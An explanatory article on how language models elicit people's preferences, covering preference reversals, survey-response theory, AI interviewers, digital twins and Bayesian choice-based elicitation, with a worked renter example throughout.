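# Asking people about their preferences through a language model: how the method of asking changes the answer

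## Why the way a question is asked can change the preference reported

Preference elicitation is any procedure that records what a person prefers by asking or observing them. Pollsters, economists and market researchers have long done this with questionnaires, interviews and choice tasks. Language models now do some of this work. A model can write the questions, read the replies and describe what the person wants, and other software can then act on that description. Psychologists have known since around 1970 that the method of asking can change the preference a person reports, even when the person is honest and paying attention.

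### One renter, three records

Imagine a renter, Ana, who is looking for a flat with the help of a software assistant.

A direct question, whether closed or open, stays the same regardless of earlier answers. For example, an online form asks a renter, "Which matters most to you: rent, size, commute or quiet?" She ticks rent.

Next, a language model interviews Ana using conversational elicitation, in which it writes each new question based on her earlier answers. It asks about her last flat, and she remembers the bar downstairs. It follows up with a probe (a question asking for a reason, an example or a clarification), and she describes a winter of bad sleep. The model records that she needs quiet and would pay more for it.

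Ana then goes through a dozen pairs of listings and picks the flat she likes better in each. This is choice-based elicitation, in which a person picks, ranks or labels concrete options and a model infers what they care about. Ana mostly picks the flat nearer her office, even when it costs £80 more a month and faces a main road, so the model gives commute the most weight and quiet the least.

Each of these records would lead to a different flat for Ana, though she was truthful each time. On the form, she had four words to choose from. The conversation reminded her of one bad winter. The listings gave the commute in minutes, which is easy to compare at a glance, but gave no figure for noise.

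Ana's answer to a question is a stated preference. The lease she eventually signs shows a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what she chooses. Her picks among invented listings fall between the two, because they look like choices but she pays no rent on them. A constructed preference is one she forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, instead of recalling one she already had. Both stated and revealed preferences can be constructed, since the term describes where a preference came from.

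AI developers want records of people's preferences for several reasons, the most obvious being personalisation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who enjoys reading tennis articles and may want either news of the professional circuit or help with their own serve. Developers also train assistants on people's judgments about which of two replies is better, and some have asked members of the public how a model should behave.

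Li and colleagues' formal set-up assumes that a person's preferences exist before anyone asks about them. It represents those preferences as a function *f*, which gives a label (say, "would read" or "would not read") to every possible input. A questioning policy interacts with the person and produces a specification *s*, such as a transcript. A model then makes predictions from *s*, and its score depends on how well they agree with *f*. But if the questioning itself helps to form the person's preferences, two policies may produce different versions of *f*, and the predictions from each could score well against its own version.

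### Procedure invariance and two bets

Economists' theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ordering of options. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), explains this by analogy with weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, you can put them on either side of a pan balance or weigh each one separately on a scale. The same object comes out heavier both ways. Choosing between two options is like using the pan balance, and pricing each one is like using the scale.

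The classic test comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They built pairs of bets like this one:

| | If you win | If you lose | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value of a bet, its average result over many plays, is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95 for the P bet and 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94 for the $ bet, so the two are almost equal. A cautious person might prefer the P bet and a bold one the $ bet, but each should put the higher price on the bet they prefer.

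In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. No money was at stake. The students chose the P bet about half the time, but 127 of them priced the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference does not explain the pattern, because students rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs they reversed as in the others.

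Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people go about each task. Someone who has to name a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but the adjustment tends to be too small. That hardly matters for the P bet, because the $4 win is already close to the bet's expected value. For the $ bet, the person has to come down from $16 to about $4, and most people stop too soon. Selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the $ bets and 7 cents below it for the P bets. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point. They compare the two side by side, and a near-certain win looks good next to a one-in-three chance. When another group of students named buying prices instead of selling prices, much of the overpricing went away and they reversed less often.

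Reversals also occurred in the third experiment, where students had more reason to take care than when answering imaginary questions. Fourteen students received individual instruction, played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Six reversed in every pair where they had chosen the P bet, and five more did so some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed their interview with one student who had chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 on three occasions. He also priced both bets three times, asking 500, 650 and then 550 points for the long shot, and 400 each time for the bet he preferred. At his final prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he likes better, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the process.

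The researchers talked eleven students through such inconsistencies. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three more changed only after hearing about the money trap, and two stood by all their answers. The student in the transcript was consistent within each method, and he chose the same bet all three times. Repeating the question in the same format, the usual check on whether an answer is reliable, would not have revealed the inconsistency.

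The effect proved hard to get rid of. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments in 1979 with the declared aim of discrediting the psychologists' work as applied to economics, and still found the reversals. In a later study, Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed 90% of reversals to a failure of procedure invariance and only 10% to circular preferences. Economists eventually eliminated reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but an interview about flats or political values normally has none of these.

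The effect also appears outside gambling. In one problem Slovic describes, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people need a reason for a choice, and "it saves more lives" is a very good one, whereas filling in a number forces them to trade lives against money. Anyone who wants to record values will face this discrepancy, and people still dispute which answer, if either, is the real one.

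### What people build an answer from

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences during elicitation, especially when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He cites a proposal that designers of surveys on environmental values should work as architects who help build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists who hope to uncover one that is already there.

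A recent experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a method uncovers a preference or creates one. In *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), 16 writers used an interface that samples many versions of a draft from a language model, finds the stylistic dimensions on which they differ most, and turns those into sliders. The writers valued the sliders, but 15 of the 16 said they would not have thought of those changes if they had been writing their own instructions. They may have formed the preference when they saw the slider, or they may have disliked over-eager prose for years without having a name for it. The study cannot settle which, because it relies on the impressions of 16 people.

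Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, propose that most people hold a mix of considerations on most issues, where a consideration is a reason for favouring one side over the other. A question brings a sample of these to mind, weighted too heavily towards whatever the questionnaire or recent events have made salient, and the person answers from that sample. The theory accounts for a long-standing problem in opinion research, which is that people's answers change between surveys. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same two political questions six months apart in 1980, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and chance alone would have produced about 30%. Zaller and Feldman think answers change because people have several opinions at once. Earlier scholars had argued either that many people have no real opinion or that they have a firm one which surveys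 measure badly.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect of sampling could be. Suppose Ana holds ten considerations about paying extra for a quiet flat, six in favour and four against. Three come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority. She will then say yes two times in three, and two separate askings will agree only 56% of the time. Now suppose the question mentions the extra rent, so that one consideration against always takes one of the three places. She says yes only if both of the others are in favour, and the chance of that is 6/9 × 5/8, or about 42%. One reminder has turned a likely yes into a likely no, and her ten considerations are exactly what they were. (Real people presumably weigh some considerations more than others, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

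### Where a language model can alter the answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four stages, usually called comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. *The psychology of survey response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) sets out a full theory of how people answer surveys. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) applies the four stages to AI interviewers, which are language models that conduct conversational interviews by text or voice.

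At the comprehension stage, a person works out what the question is about, partly from what came just before it. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress. The share in favour was 12.5% after neutral questions and 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because people took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with another unfamiliar issue and explained that issue in the question. A language model controls both the wording of a question and what comes before it. Because it words questions afresh for each person, two renters may answer different questions and have their answers recorded under the same item.

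People also try not to repeat themselves in conversation. In one survey, fewer people said they were very happy overall if they had just rated their marriage, perhaps because they took the general question to mean "apart from your marriage". This finding does not always replicate. After talking about noise for ten minutes, Ana might leave quiet out of a final list of priorities because she thinks she has already covered it.

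Zaller's sampling happens during retrieval, which is also where examples and follow-ups can most affect the answer. Respondents who had answered four questions on women's rights showed more support for legal abortion than those who had answered four on traditional values, and a neutral group fell in between. Tourangeau and Rasinski warn that getting people to think harder can strengthen this effect. If earlier questions have tilted the sample, more thought may just bring up more beliefs of the same kind, at least until the person has gone through nearly everything they believe on the subject. An AI interviewer's instructions therefore matter a good deal. Austin and colleagues told theirs to probe for specific reasons, find out whether the respondent was open to counter-arguments, avoid leading questions, and stop after three follow-ups. Even so, people who answered a fixed question and then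 explained themselves to the AI gave more polarised answers when asked the question again.

To combine what has come to mind into a judgment, people need a standard. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States. Among people who were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said they would, presumably because the earlier question made them think about fairness. The standard can also be a memory. People who briefly recalled good events from their past then rated their present lives as less happy than people who recalled bad ones did, because they compared the present with the past. When people recalled the events vividly and in detail, this contrast disappeared and their ratings followed the mood of the memory instead. A probe is a request for that sort of detail, so whether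 Ana's bad winter makes her current flat seem fine or dreadful may depend on how long the model keeps her talking about it.

At the response stage, a person fits their judgment to the options on offer and may edit it before answering. The options depend on the question format. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoyed articles about health and wellness, open questions about hobbies and why they appealed, and made-up article titles to accept or reject. Yes-or-no questions leave the most room for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question or summary proposes. People can also edit their answers to be consistent with earlier ones or to protect their image. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to whoever is asking, depends on who seems to be listening. Ana may tell her own assistant that she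 throws loud parties, but she probably won't tell a letting agency's chatbot. If either one reads back "so quiet matters most to you" and asks whether that is right, the easiest response is to agree.

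## Choosing between direct questions, conversation and choices

A form, a conversation and a set of choices each gave a different picture of Ana, so whoever builds her flat-hunting assistant has to choose a method before writing any questions. The best method depends on what the answers are for. An assistant that shortlists flats has to predict which ones Ana will like, whereas an architect planning a new block would rather learn about wants that nobody had thought of. Researchers compare methods by how well the record predicts the person's later choices, how many needs or considerations turn up, how much effort the person has to make, and how much the method costs. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

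### Scoring predictions

Researchers test a model's predictions against held-out choices, which are judgments the person makes but the model does not see. Suppose a model has interviewed Ana and must give the probability that she will want to view each of three new flats. Ana looks at the listings and says yes or no to each. The score p(correct) is the probability the model gave to her actual answer.

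| Flat | Model's probability of a yes | Ana's answer | p(correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet street, 40-minute commute | 0.80 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Above a café, 15-minute commute | 0.60 | No | 0.40 |
| Main road, 10-minute commute | 0.30 | No | 0.70 |

The average is 0.63. If the model would have given every flat 0.50 without the interview, then the interview has added 0.13.

The model's plain accuracy would be two out of three, since it was on the right side of 50% for the first and last flats. A second model that gave the same flats 0.55, 0.95 and 0.45 would have the same accuracy, but its p(correct) would be only 0.38, because it was almost certain about the flat it got wrong. Li and colleagues preferred p(correct) because nobody can always guess another person's answer, and they wanted a score that took the model's uncertainty into account.

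p(correct), the probability the model gives to the person's actual answer, is an imperfect measure of what the model has learned. A model that is 80% sure of a yes has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it reports 80%, and 0.80 if it reports 100%. So p(correct) can rise because the model reports more extreme probabilities, even if it has learned nothing new. As a check, Li and colleagues also measured how reliably the model ranked items people accepted above items they rejected, which more extreme probabilities alone cannot improve. The general pattern held, with smaller gains and more noise.

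Another weakness of held-out tests is that they favor methods that ask questions in the same format as the test. If the test consists of choices, a method that asks for choices has an advantage. For the student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, a record of his choices would have predicted his next choice perfectly but the next price he gave badly.

### What people say matters and what they pick

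The easiest way to learn what matters to someone is to ask them. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tried this with software that offers to draft emails. They showed each of 50 people who handle email at work 15 pairs of invented situations, and asked which email in each pair they would rather have help with. The emails varied in how urgent they were, how much effort they took to compose, how important the sender was, and whether they were routine. At the end, participants ranked these four features by importance.

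Asked to rank features from 1 (most important) to 4, participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18. In their choices, effort correlated at 0.60 with how strongly they wanted help, while urgency's correlation was about zero. Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with three simple rules that differed only in the weights they gave each feature. Weights taken from the participants' own rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, equal weights 58.9%, and weights taken from the choices 61.3%.

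So asking people what mattered did slightly worse than not asking. The differences are small, though, and Lai and colleagues' description of a "complete preference inversion" is too strong because people ranked urgency and effort almost equally. The weights taken from choices also had an advantage because the test used similar choices. A factor can also matter to individuals but average out to zero across the group. For example, some people may want help because an email is urgent, while others refuse it because they have no time to check the draft.

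Lai and colleagues also compared the reasons people gave. Urgency came up in 20% of the explanations people wrote straight after a choice and in 66% of their reflections at the end. Most of this increase seems to come from the reflections covering more themes (2.8 on average, compared with about one per explanation) rather than from distortion in hindsight. As a share of all the themes mentioned, urgency only rose from about 20% to about 24%. It was already the most common reason people gave straight after choosing, even though it didn't predict their choices. People may give it as a reason because it sounds like a good one, much as "it saves more lives" did in Slovic's road-safety problem.

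### What five minutes of questions can add

If people are poor at saying what matters, a model might do better by asking them more specific questions. The usual starting point for this idea is a set of experiments by Li and colleagues (2023), who classify the ways of telling a computer what you want along two axes. The first is whether the method is interactive, meaning that earlier answers affect what comes next, or passive. The second is whether the person labels examples or writes free text.

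| | Examples | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Passive** | Label whatever examples come up | Write a prompt describing what you want |
| **Interactive** | Label the examples that software selects as most informative | Answer questions that a language model writes as it goes |

Software that selects examples, in some versions by Bayesian rules, has existed for decades. Li and colleagues call the bottom-right cell generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It covers their yes-or-no questions and their open questions. It also covers their examples, because a language model invents them instead of drawing them from a fixed pool.

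They also propose that a good method should minimise α × cost + β × error, averaged over people. Cost is the time and effort the person spends, error is the average gap between the model's predictions and the person's judgments, and α and β set how much each one matters. Suppose each minute of Ana's time adds 1 point. A one-minute form leaves the model's predictions off by 0.40 on average, and a five-minute interview leaves them off by 0.30. For recommending newspaper articles, Ana might set β at 20, so the form scores 1 + 8 = 9 points and the interview 5 + 6 = 11. For flats she might set β at 100, so the form scores 1 + 40 = 41 and the interview 5 + 30 = 35. The form is better for articles and the interview is better for flats, because errors matter more to her when she is choosing a flat.

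Li and colleagues allowed five minutes for each method and compared the predictions GPT-4 made from the results. They recruited 388 people, mostly through the website Prolific, and assigned each person one method and one task. Some described which online articles they would like to read, some said when it would be ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and some explained what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 asked the questions. The participants then judged a set of test items, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from the transcript. A comparison group spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from that paragraph.

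People differed enough to make asking worthwhile. On average, they disagreed on a test item about as much as if a little over a fifth of them had answered differently from the rest. Every kind of GATE questioning improved predictions compared with no questioning, but in the email task only the improvement from invented examples was statistically reliable.

GATE had mixed results against the paragraphs that people wrote for themselves. Li and colleagues count its final predictions as better in six of ten settings. On a score that also rewards learning quickly (the area under the curve of the gain in p(correct), plotted minute by minute), GATE was ahead in seven. Yes-or-no questions were ahead in all three tasks, although the bread task had too few people to rule out chance. Open questions did best at recommending articles, where they clearly beat both ways of labelling existing articles. People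 generally found answering yes-or-no questions or judging examples less demanding than writing a paragraph.

Yes-or-no questions may have done well partly because the test items also asked for a yes or a no. People who tend to say yes regardless of the question (acquiescence) could have done so in both the interview and the test, which would make the predictions look better. Participants could also look back at their earlier answers while judging the test items. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition where it differed from those answers, but could not check whether they did.

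The email task shows why a written description can fail. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". They had probably just listed the endings they could think of, and recognised another when they saw it. In this task, predictions from written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made without any description, though that may be noise. People also overestimated how much their descriptions covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test items and 3.9 afterwards. In the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

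### Half an hour about windows and doors

Li and colleagues had no group that answered a fixed list of questions, so their results cannot show whether adapting the questions to the answers helps. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. They interviewed American homeowners about replacing windows and doors, a purchase people tend to think about for some time. They randomly assigned people to an AI interviewer or to a static interview, with fixed open-ended questions and no follow-ups based on the answers. Professional moderators interviewed a smaller group, recruited separately from the same online pool.

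All the interviews covered the same topics and took about half an hour. When asked about the purchase, for example, people in the static interview saw one question with a list of points to cover, such as what prompted the purchase, what research they did and who was involved. They recorded a single spoken answer. The AI interviewer, which ran on GPT-5.1 and had a synthetic voice, received the same points as an objective and could ask follow-up questions. Deng and colleagues planned to spend about $5,000 on each method at market prices, which is why there were so few human interviews.

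| | AI interviewer | Static interview | Human moderator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Minutes the participant spoke | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Distinct customer needs found | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| Needs found in 24 interviews | 111.5 | 75.9 | 109 |
| Cost per need | $19 | $27 | $36 |

A customer need here is a benefit the customer wants, such as lower energy bills, not a product feature or an opinion. Per interview, the AI found about as many needs as the professionals did and far more than the static questions did. It also covered more of the planned themes than the static interview in three of the four parts of the conversation, even after Deng and colleagues adjusted for answer length. People sounded more positive, energetic and assertive when they talked to a human. They enjoyed the AI interview and the static one about equally.

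The count of needs is probably too high. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o extract needs from the transcripts and then used software to merge similar ones, which left 252. Among the most common are "Desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement", "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" and another about being assured of cost-effectiveness. A product manager would call these one need. People who talk for twice as long will express the same wish in more ways, which may explain some of the AI interviewer's lead.

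The $33 price of a static interview includes a $20 fee for the AI interviewing platform, which Deng and colleagues used for both methods. Someone who could record the static answers without paying that fee would spend about $11 per need, compared with $19 for the AI interviewer, but would get a shorter list. An AI interviewer therefore makes most sense for someone who wants the longest list they can get from a limited number of people.

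Deng and colleagues also built a digital twin of each participant in the AI and static groups. A digital twin is a language model that is given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. The twins predicted how people would rate two mailers and two commercials on a five-point scale and rank some marketing claims. Accuracy on the ratings runs from 0, for answers at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, for identical answers. Twins built from AI interviews scored 0.743, and twins built from static interviews scored 0.742. The two kinds of twin predicted the rankings equally well.

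Both scores mean that the twins were off by about one point out of five on average. Twins that had only demographic facts, such as age and income, scored 0.731 in the AI group and 0.726 in the static group. Adding the whole interview and some questionnaires about shopping habits therefore reduced the average error by only 0.05 or 0.06 of a point. With so little to gain from any interview, a clear difference between the two kinds would have been surprising. The result is good evidence that probing brought no large improvement for this task, but weaker evidence that probing never helps prediction.

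### Why both results could be right

Li and colleagues compared their questions with a nearly blank page, whereas Deng and colleagues' static questions already listed what to talk about. Such a list helps in much the same way as an interviewer, by reminding people of things they would otherwise leave out. The GATE questions may have helped for the same reason. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to cover a new aspect with each question, and in the article task to favor breadth over depth, so its questions were closer to a list of topics than to an interview with many follow-up questions. Deng and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that the gains come from what people are asked about, and that adapting the questions adds little.

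The two tests also differed in how closely they matched the questions. In the GATE experiments, people answered questions about email addresses and then judged email addresses. In the window study, nobody discussed the mailers or commercials beforehand, and a person's reaction to a handwritten-style mailer may have little to do with how they chose their last front door. Deng and colleagues found that the twins did better when more of a person's explanation for a rating could be traced to the interview. When they then gave each twin the person's response to the other mailer or commercial, accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, more than three times the gain from the AI interview. The twins may have learned how generously each person uses a five-point scale, since similar help with the rankings made no reliable difference.

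Discovery and prediction also need different information. If a probe gets every renter to mention that they want a working lift, the architect has learned something useful. But that answer won't help predict how Ana's choice of flat will differ from another renter's, because both want the lift. Deng and colleagues count a need as soon as one person mentions it, whereas prediction improves only when an answer distinguishes one person from another. A conversation can therefore produce a longer list of needs without better predictions.

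A last possibility is that interviews bring out considered reasons, while people react to advertising quickly. If so, more probing would give a twin more considered reasons to work from. A language model rated people's explanations of their reactions to the mailers at 1.31 and their twins' explanations at 2.18, on a scale from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical). Deng and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and the difference in style accounted for only a modest part of the error. The match between questions and test is a better-supported explanation, because changing what the twins received changed how well they predicted.

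### Two-hour interviews and people's own consistency

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for two hours each, following the script of the American Voices Project, a study of everyday life in the United States. The participants also filled in surveys and took part in behavioural experiments. The researchers then gave a language model each person's data and had it predict that person's withheld answers.

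In the November 2026 version of the paper, a model given only a person's demographics correctly predicted 60.4% of their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its accuracy was 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the person's survey answers, and 72.8% with both. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time. The accuracy with the interview was about 87% of that figure.

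A model can predict people's answers more accurately than people agree with themselves. In the earlier example, Ana's answers about paying for quiet agreed with each other only 56% of the time, but a model that always predicted yes would have been right 67% of the time. So a model could in principle beat 79.5%, and a score of 87% does not mean that it has captured 87% of what there is to know about a person. Park and colleagues got closer to people's own consistency, with 75.2% accuracy, by training an open-weight model on other participants' data, including their answers to the target questions.

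Deng and colleagues criticise this work because the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the test, including political views, values and family background, so some of the accuracy may come from people having already more or less answered the test questions. They also object that it didn't compare the interview with a static version, so nobody can say how much the follow-ups contributed.

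How much the overlap matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict political attitudes should ask about politics, but shouldn't expect the same interview to predict reactions to a window advertisement. In the new version of the paper, fixed survey questions predicted as well as two hours of conversation, which fits what Deng and colleagues found. This only partly answers whether follow-up questions help. The surveys and interviews asked about different things, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the questions.

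Park and colleagues also had people make economic choices for real money. Neither surveys nor interviews improved predictions of those choices, although both improved predictions of personality traits. How people describe themselves may have little to do with how they behave in economic games. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict spending from a conversation.

### Attributes first, then items

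A conversation can include choices, and Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, studied when to use them in assistants that recommend films. Such an assistant can ask about attributes, as in "What kinds of movies do you usually enjoy?", or name two films and ask which one the person would prefer. They showed 328 people eight scenarios, ranging from someone with only a vague idea of what they want to someone with specific tastes, and asked which reply they would like from the assistant.

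People mostly chose the attribute question in the early scenarios, but the share choosing the item question rose steadily and was larger in the later ones. Only 21% said that attribute questions worked in every situation, and only 25% said so of item questions. When annotators marked where the assistant needed to ask about preferences in real conversations about films, they favoured a mixture of attributes and items 47% of the time. But they often disagreed about whether a question was needed at all, with an agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

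This order makes sense given how people build answers. Someone with no film in mind can still say "something funny", but the assistant would learn very little from their choice between two films they have never heard of. Later on, choosing between two real films can reveal a taste that the person can't put into words. But Xia and colleagues asked people which question they would prefer to receive, and the question people prefer may not be informative. Results from their own recommender also suggest that matching people's preferences about replies differs from recommending well. When they replaced its separate components for asking questions and recommending with a single general one, it put the right film in its top ten slightly more often (33.5% of the time instead of 31.4%), but became worse at identifying which of two replies the annotators had preferred.

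### Matching the format to the purpose

Combining methods often gives better predictions than choosing one. Park and colleagues' best result without extra training came from using surveys and interviews together. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports a similar result for recommender systems. The best predictions came from combining written descriptions of what a person likes with the usual method, which relies on the choices of people with similar histories. When the system had little history, the descriptions alone predicted much better than the usual method, and they remained competitive as the history grew.

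Combining methods also takes more of people's time, so the table lists a method to start with for some common purposes.

| Purpose | Format to start with | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding needs nobody has thought of | AI interview with probes | It found more needs per interview than static questions did (Deng and colleagues) |
| Hearing from many people about known topics on a small budget | Static interview that lists the points to cover | It supported equally good predictions, and it can be cheaper without an AI platform (Deng and colleagues' figures) |
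| Predicting ratings or choices of a particular kind | A few examples of the same kind | One similar response helped more than a half-hour interview, at least for ratings |
| Predicting attitudes on many subjects | Survey, with an interview added if people have time | Each did equally well alone, and the two together did better (Park and colleagues) |
| Writing rules with awkward exceptions | Yes-or-no questions and invented edge cases | People leave out cases that they recognise on sight (Li and colleagues) |
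| Recommending to a new user | Questions about attributes, then choices between items | Users prefer this order, though its accuracy is untested (Xia and colleagues) |
| Comparing groups or tracking change | Direct questions in fixed wording | Everyone answers the same question |

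## Asking through choices: how the next comparison is picked

The assistant would have learned almost nothing from Ana's dozen pairs of listings if one flat in every pair had been both cheaper and nearer her office, because she would have kept picking that one. Statisticians have studied how to choose informative questions since the 1950s, but their methods need someone to list the relevant features first. A language model can now write that list and put the resulting questions into ordinary English.

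### Who does what

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built a system called OPEN that splits the work between a language model and a statistical learner. (In GATE, a language model did all of it.) They tried it on news articles, but the steps would be the same for flats:

1. The language model reads a short description of the task and lists ten features that might matter, such as low rent or a short commute, in order of likely importance.
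2. The learner gives each feature a weight, a number for how strongly it attracts or repels this person. It doesn't know Ana's weights yet, so it starts with a range of guesses centred on zero. The range is wider for features near the top of the list, because Handa and colleagues assume that people differ more on the things that matter most.
3. The learner goes through the pairs of options it could show and finds the one whose answer should tell it the most. Each option in OPEN has two of the ten features, which makes 45 possible options and 990 pairs.
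4. The language model turns that pair into a question, with an invented example of each option.
5. Ana picks one. The learner shifts its guesses towards weights that would have made her answer likely, and goes back to step 3.

The learner stores its guesses about Ana as a set of imaginary people, each with their own weights. After each answer, it gives more importance to the people who would probably have made the same choice as Ana, then draws a new set that resembles them. To predict what she will think of a real flat, the language model rates the flat on the ten features and the learner applies the weights to those ratings.

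A flat's score is the sum of the weights of its features. The learner converts scores into choices with a logistic formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(Ana picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the two flats have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 90% if A is 2.2 points ahead. The formula therefore allows for people mistakenly choosing the lower-scoring flat, which is more common when the scores are close.

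### What one answer is worth

Suppose that the learner has narrowed Ana's main concern down to rent or her commute, each equally likely, and that her answers match her preference 90% of the time. It could show her either of these two pairs.

| Flat A | Flat B | Chance she picks A if she cares about rent | Chance she picks A if she cares about commute | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
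| £950, 40 minutes | £1,150, 15 minutes | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| £950, 15 minutes | £1,150, 40 minutes | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |

If Ana picks flat A in the first pair, the odds that she cares mainly about rent go from 50:50 to 90:10. If she picks B, they go to 10:90. The second pair would leave the odds at 50:50, because flat A is better on both counts and both kinds of renter would pick it equally often.

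Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Even odds between two possibilities are one bit of uncertainty, and odds of 90:10 are −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The answer to the first pair has therefore removed 0.53 bits. Since the learner has to choose a pair before it sees the answer, it uses an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

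expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The learner also gets no information from a pair if both kinds of renter are equally likely to choose either option. The best pairs are those where the learner can't predict Ana's choice but could if it had her weights.

A second pair like the first would give only 0.21 bits of information. Ana's second answer has an 82% chance of agreeing with her first, which would move the odds to 81:1, and an 18% chance of disagreeing, which would move them back to even.

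### OPEN's test with newspaper readers

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with Americans recruited through Prolific. Between 39 and 48 people tried each version. Participants spent five minutes answering questions about what they like to read, then picked one article from each of 15 pairs of real New York Times articles, and the system tried to predict their choices. As in the GATE experiments, the score rewarded versions that learned quickly.

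The versions differed in who picked the questions, who worded them and who made the predictions. Predictions got worse when GPT-4 made up its own pairs instead of using the learner's. They also got worse when GPT-4 instead of the learner made the predictions from the same questions and answers. In another version, people saw each option as a row of numbers, with a description of the feature each number stood for, and had to work out the question themselves. They were much less able to express their preferences, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

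Plain prompting worked best when GPT-4 asked open-ended questions and predicted from the transcript. This did far better than having GPT-4 predict from pairwise choices, but the full OPEN system did better still. So GPT-4 could learn more from people's written answers than from their choices, but the learner made better use of the choices than GPT-4 did. The study did not combine open-ended questions with the learner. *LILO* (2025) attempts something similar by having a language model turn free-text feedback into pairwise judgments that a learner can use. For example, if Ana writes that any commute under half an hour is fine, the model can judge many pairs from that one remark.

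These results favour OPEN, but with about 40 people per version, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The test also consisted of pairwise choices, which suits a method that asks for them. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a current one might make better use of the same answers.

Handa and colleagues also had participants rank the ten topics by importance. As with Lai and colleagues' email drafts, the rankings predicted people's choices poorly, and the learned weights predicted those choices better.

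### The feature that nobody listed

Suppose Ana cares most about street noise, but the language model left it off the list. If the descriptions mention only rent and commute, no two flats can differ in noise as described, and the learner has no weight for noise that an answer could change. Every possible pair then has an expected gain of zero for learning how much noise matters to her, so asking more questions doesn't help.

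The learner may also assign a high probability to a wrong conclusion. Suppose Ana has no strong feelings about rent or commute and answers three trade-off pairs by tossing a coin. All three answers will point the same way one time in four, and the learner will then assign a 99.9% probability to its conclusion about what she cares about.

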